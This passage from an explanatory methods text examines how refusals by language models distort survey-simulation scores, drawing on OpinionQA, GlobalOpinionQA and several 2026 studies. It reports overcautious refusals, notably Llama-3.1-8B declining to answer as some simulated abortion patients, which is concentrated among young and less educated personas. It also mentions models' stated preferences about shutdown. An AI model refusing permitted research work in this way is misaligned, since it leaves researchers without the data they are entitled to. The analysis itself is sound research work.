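It also fails if the missing answers differ from those of similar people who did answer. When people say "don't know" to hide an unpopular view, their answers are missing because of that view, and the recorded answers offer no direct way to correct for this. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could do better. They took 140 questions from the surveys behind OpinionQA, deleted half the answers to each, filled them in again, and checked whether the 95% confidence interval for the link between each opinion and political ideology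 contained the true value.

When the deletions depended on people's known ideology, a standard statistical method succeeded in 95% of cases and the best language model approach in 88%. When the deletions depended on the missing answer itself, the statistical method succeeded in 88% and the best language model approach in 89%. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend the statistical method as the default, and the language models needed at least hundreds of times more computing power. Their test measured a relationship between two variables, which this kind of missing data can distort less than it distorts the share of people who agree, so a reference distribution could be further off than these figures suggest. A language model is especially unsuitable for filling in a reference survey, because other models would then score higher for agreeing with its guesses.

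A researcher who can't defend any assumption about the missing people can still calculate limits, as in the earlier example of a 3% response rate. True agreement is 40% if all 30 missing people would have disagreed and 70% if all would have agreed, so Model A's Wasserstein score could be anything from 0.80 to 1. On the left-right scale in the European study, where 14.9% gave no answer, the same calculation would leave a range of up to 0.149.

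## When the model refuses: from OpinionQA to the studies of 2026

Models leave survey questions unanswered too. A model may pick a "refused" option, or write that an AI has no personal opinions and pick nothing. Both count as *model refusals*. How often they occur depends on the model, the topic, and how the researcher asks. Some ways of asking make a written refusal impossible.

### The "Refused" option in OpinionQA

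OpinionQA questions typically list "Refused" as the last option. It has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", so Santurkar and colleagues left it out of the representativeness score and compared refusals separately. For a question with answers A to D and "Refused" as E, a model's refusal rate is

$$\frac{P(E)}{P(A)+P(B)+P(C)+P(D)+P(E)},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model's next token is that letter. The table gives the rates over the whole dataset.

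| Who answered | Training | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| People in Pew's panel | – | 1.5% |
| j1-grande (AI21 Labs) | Text prediction only | 21.2% |
| ada (OpenAI) | Text prediction only | 17.1% |
| davinci (OpenAI) | Text prediction only | 13.7% |
| j1-jumbo (AI21 Labs) | Text prediction only | 13.2% |
| text-ada-001 (OpenAI) | Further training | 16.4% |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21 Labs) | Further training | 13.1% |
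| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Further training | 3.8% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Further training | 2.0% |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | Further training | 1.8% |

In the main text, Santurkar and colleagues call all the models' refusal rates low and mention figures of 1% to 2%. Only two of the nine models had rates in that range, and six had rates of 13% or more, over eight times the human rate. In an appendix, they add that models trained with human feedback refuse less than the others, but only three of the five models trained this way had clearly lower rates.

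The high rates probably have little to do with reluctance. A model that split its choices evenly among four answers and "Refused" would choose "Refused" 20% of the time, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found that models trained only to predict text do split their choices almost evenly. AI21 disclosed probabilities for only the ten most likely tokens. When an answer's letter was not among them, Santurkar and colleagues gave it the highest probability it could have had, which may also have inflated the rates for AI21's models.

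The human refusal rate is not quite comparable either. People who take Pew's surveys online refuse by leaving a question blank, while the models' list of answers included "Refused". Survey experiments on offering "don't know" as an option suggest that people would also have given fewer substantive answers if their list had included an option not to answer.

### Picking "Refused" and writing a refusal

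A model that writes "I don't have personal opinions" starts with the word "I", which is not one of the answer letters. The researcher keeps only the probabilities of those letters, so the refusal appears in neither the score nor the refusal rate.

Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, with "Refused" as C. One model gives A a probability of 0.06, B 0.03 and C 0.01. The remaining 0.90 goes to "I", the start of a written refusal. Counting only the three options, its measured refusal rate is $0.01/0.10=10\%$, though it would refuse about nine times in ten if it were free to write. A second model gives A 0.66, B 0.33 and C 0.01, and almost never refuses. After the researcher removes C and rescales, both models have the same distribution, 67% for A and 33% for B, so they get the same representativeness score.

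This probably did little harm in 2023. Santurkar and colleagues checked how much probability the models gave to the substantive answers. It was at least 30% on average, and notably higher for models trained with human feedback. Those models are the most likely to refuse, so they can't often have been about to refuse in this format. Anyone using the method on a newer model should repeat the check and look at individual topics, since a high average can hide a few subjects on which the model nearly always declines.

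### Prompts that force a choice

Durmus and colleagues went further in GlobalOpinionQA by writing the beginning of the model's reply, something like "If I had to select one of the options, my answer would be (". The natural next token after the open bracket is a letter, so the model is unlikely to start a disclaimer there.

The model can still add a disclaimer if it goes on writing after its answer. In one reply, it said it was "somewhat satisfied" with the way democracy was working in "our country", then explained that it was an AI assistant and did not really have opinions on the subject. On sex between unmarried adults, it chose "depends on the situation" and added that it did not make moral judgements. The score counts both as ordinary answers, though someone who read the full replies might well call them refusals.

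An instruction to choose is weaker than a reply that the researcher has already begun, as the repeated refusals in the European study show.

Much less is known about whether a forced answer matches what the same model would say in conversation. The best recent evidence on how much the format matters concerns a different subject, the preferences that models express about their own treatment. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) presented 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models in five formats. One format made the model choose between two outcomes. Two others offered the model points that came with a penalty, to find the level at which it stopped taking them. Averaged over the models, the ranking of outcomes in the first format correlated at 0.01 and −0.29 with the rankings in the other two.

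Questions about a model's own shutdown may be unusually sensitive to wording, so the result may not hold for attitudes to taxes or immigration. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model has one fixed answer that a forcing prompt simply reveals.

### Refusals in newer studies

In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) gave six models a 20-item questionnaire about the stigma of having an abortion. The models answered as 627 fictional women whose ages, education, religion and other traits matched the totals for a real sample of American clinic patients. The prompt told them to choose exactly one option per item and write nothing else.

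Only Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused. In three runs it refused for 52, 64 and 55 of the 627 women, and it refused at least once for 107 of them (17%). The refusal rate varied greatly depending on who the woman was.

| Characteristic | Group refused most often | Group refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 15 to 18 (60.0%) | 19 to 24 (6.6%) |
| Race or ethnicity | "Other" (75.0%) | White (8.1%) |
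| Education | Less than high school (61.2%) | Some college (4.2%) |
| Religiosity | Very religious (42.6%) | Somewhat religious (7.8%) |

Some replies objected that the request involved a minor. Others said that the answer options would stigmatise women who have had abortions, or that the model could not produce content promoting or condoning abortion. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model's safety training silenced the socially vulnerable people whose experience the questionnaire was designed to measure.

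The figures only partly support this. The model also refused more often for college graduates (17.3%) than for women with some college, and much more often than average for women who were not religious at all (24.0%) and women over 40 (34.2%). For each of the four characteristics, it refused least often for the most common group, so it may have reacted to unusual profiles as much as to vulnerable ones, though nobody has tested this. The groups also overlap. At most 7 of the 35 women aged 15 to 18 had any college education, compared with about three-quarters of all 627 women, so we can't use these rates to separate the effect of youth from that of education.

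In the loneliness study, by contrast, Li and colleagues found no refusals. They scheduled 9,000 answers from three models, and 8,911 were usable. They read all 72 answers that had the wrong format or impossible values to check for disguised refusals, and found none. The models could answer "prefer not to say" in 5,400 of the 9,000 cases, but only five answers were incomplete for that reason. These models were slightly too willing to answer, since 1.6% of the probability sample and 2.6% of the opt-in sample of real people in the same age groups lacked a complete set of answers.

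Missing answers are a bigger problem with political questions. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four experiments on how people form opinions about subjects such as fracking and tax cuts. Ten models answered without being assigned a persona. The researchers dropped a model from an experiment's analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any one condition. This is a strict rule, since each experiment had between 12 and 26 conditions. It removed 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, including all four for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Pate and colleagues also report that the information in the prompt may affect whether a model opts out of answering. If so, the conditions are harder to compare, because they differ in which answers are missing as well as in what the models were told.

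Hung's study provides the clearest evidence on the role of format. It sorted more than 11,000 replies into usable answers, refusals, hedges, deflections and malformed text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63.3% of the time and refused 18.4% of the time. Refusals were most common when the model had to give a rate at which it would trade one outcome for another.

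Hung concludes that refusal depends on the combination of model and format, and the published totals allow a rough check. The trading format drew about 206 refusals in 2,400 attempts, and Claude made 300 of those attempts. The other seven models refused about 27 times in the entire study. Claude must therefore have refused at least 179 of its 300 trading questions, or about 60%, but no more than about 8% of the questions in the other four formats. A researcher who tried only one format could have judged Claude either very reluctant or quite cooperative, depending on which one.

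### What each treatment does to the score

Researchers can handle refusals in several ways, and the choice can change which model looks more representative. Suppose a survey has five questions on the economy and five on abortion and immigration. When the prompt forces both models to answer every question, Model 1 scores 0.85 on each economic question and 0.75 on each of the others, while Model 2 scores 0.90 and 0.60. When the models are free to refuse, Model 1 still answers everything, but Model 2 declines four of the five questions on abortion and immigration.

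| Treatment | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Force an answer to every question | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Drop Model 2's refusals | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Drop the four questions for both models | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Ask again (Model 2 then answers two of the four) and drop the rest | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Give each refusal a score of 0 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Model 2 ranks first only when the researcher drops refusals without asking the questions again. Dropping them helps Model 2 because it refuses the questions on which its answers match people's answers least.

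#### Dropping answers, questions or models

Dropping refusals leaves each model with its own set of questions, which can make comparisons between models misleading, as Pate and colleagues' results show. They measured how closely the models' opinions moved with people's from one condition to the next, and averaged the correlations over the experiments that remained for each model. An older model from Mistral has the highest average, 0.42, compared with 0.24 for GPT-4o mini. But the Mistral model's average comes from a single experiment, on which GPT-4o mini did better, with 0.53. GPT-4o mini's average is lower because it also includes the three experiments that the Mistral model's missing answers ruled out.

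Dropping the question for everyone, as in the European study, makes the comparison fair but narrows the range of subjects it covers. Which subjects remain depends on the model that refuses most often.

Dropping a whole model can discard the most data. Only about 5% of the scores in Hung's design were missing, but the statistical method required a complete table, so three of the eight models, including Claude, had to be dropped. Before the study, all eight had passed a 50-question trial meant to catch models that refuse too often. The trial was unlikely to predict the problem if it did not use the same formats as the study.

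For simulated respondents, the bias can come from the people as well as the questions. Suppose half the simulated people are graduates, and a policy has the support of 70% of them and 40% of everyone else, or 55% overall. The model refuses to answer for 5% of the graduates and 60% of the others. Among the answers that remain, 70% come from graduates, and support rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.95\times0.70+0.5\times0.40\times0.40}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.40}\approx 0.61.$$

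If 55% is also the correct human figure, a perfect simulation would score 0.94 instead of 1. Averaging within each group first and then weighting the two groups equally brings the estimate back to 55%. This works only if the people the model refused to play would have answered like the others in their group.

#### Asking again

Repeating the question takes little effort and recovers many answers. Sharma and colleagues ran each questionnaire three times and averaged the usable runs, which left only 17 of the 107 affected women without any data.

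The method works best when refusals happen at random, and these did not. Llama refused about 9% of the time. If every woman had faced the same 9% risk on each run, about 156 would have had at least one refusal, and probably none, or at most one or two, would have had three. In fact, 107 had at least one and 17 had three. Because the refusals were concentrated among the same women, even a hundred runs might leave some of them without an answer. The answers Llama does give may also be unrepresentative if it is more likely to comply when its answer would be mild.

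Rewording the question until the model answers is riskier. The new format can change the answer, as the weak correlations in Hung's study suggest, and the human respondents answered the original wording.

#### Reporting refusals separately

Santurkar and colleagues reported refusals alongside the score, and Sharma and colleagues treated them as a finding in their own right. Reporting refusals separately loses the least information, provided the report breaks them down by topic or persona. A reader who saw only an overall refusal rate of 40% for Model 2 would not know that it answers every question about the economy and almost none about abortion or immigration.

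A study also has to count refusals separately from other failures. Hermes, an open model in Hung's study, gave usable answers only 37.1% of the time, far less often than Claude, but it refused just 1.3% of the time. More than half its replies were malformed, and many ran into the length limit. Counting every unusable reply as a refusal would have made Hermes appear to refuse more often than any of the other seven models.

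Broken replies can bias a result too. In the loneliness study, Li and colleagues had to discard between six and nine replies in four groups of 50 simulated older people, and several of those replies contained low loneliness scores. The bias was probably small, because the average for those groups was already close to the lowest possible score.

#### Matching refusals to human non-answers

GlobalOpinionQA treats "DK/Refused" as one more option when it appears on the list, so a model gets credit for choosing it as often as people do. A mismatch can greatly lower the score. Most Ukrainians did not answer the question about Viktor Orbán, so a model that always took a position on it could score no more than 0.32.

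A model can also refuse more often than people do. If 1.5% of people refuse a question and a model refuses 21% of the time, as j1-grande did on average, its Jensen-Shannon score can't exceed 0.72, even if its other answers match people's answers perfectly. A model that refuses 2% of the time could score 0.98. Whether this penalty is sensible depends on whether a model's refusal is the same kind of thing as a person's.

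### A missing answer or a position

One view is that a refusal is missing data. The model has acquired a leaning in training, but later training keeps it from stating that leaning. The forced answers in GlobalOpinionQA are consistent with this view, since the model picked an option readily and disclaimed it only afterwards. So are Llama's responses for the 90 women in the abortion study for whom it refused on some runs and answered on others. If the refusal is only a filter, the researcher should try to measure the leaning behind it.

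The other view is that a refusal counts as an answer. Santurkar and colleagues write that any response to a subjective question, including a refusal, encodes an opinion that can affect users. A chatbot that discusses tax rates freely but declines to discuss abortion gives its users an impression of which subjects are open to debate. Its developers may have intended this, and forcing the model to choose an answer letter would then measure behaviour that users rarely see.

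In most cases, the purpose of the study should determine how the researcher handles refusals. If the study is about what a chatbot passes on to its users, the main results should include the refusal rate by topic, next to the score on the questions the model answered. Forced answers are still worth collecting, because they can reveal a leaning that affects the model's advice or summaries, but the researcher should label them as forced.

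Simulated respondents are a different case because the model is supposed to answer as somebody else. If a model simulating a woman answers "prefer not to say", it is still in its role, and the researcher can compare it with real women who gave the same answer. When Llama wrote that it could not create content condoning abortion, it had dropped the role. No woman in the original sample could have given that answer, so a high rate of such replies cannot count as a good match for human nonresponse.

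A model's refusal rates can resemble human non-answer rates by accident. In real surveys, the least educated people are the most likely to choose a no-opinion option, and Llama refused most often when simulating women who had not finished high school. But its refusal messages contained none of the reasons that lead people to say "don't know". A researcher who wants to reproduce human non-answers should give the model the same non-answer option that the questionnaire gave people, count only the times the model chooses that option in character, and treat every written refusal as a failed simulation.
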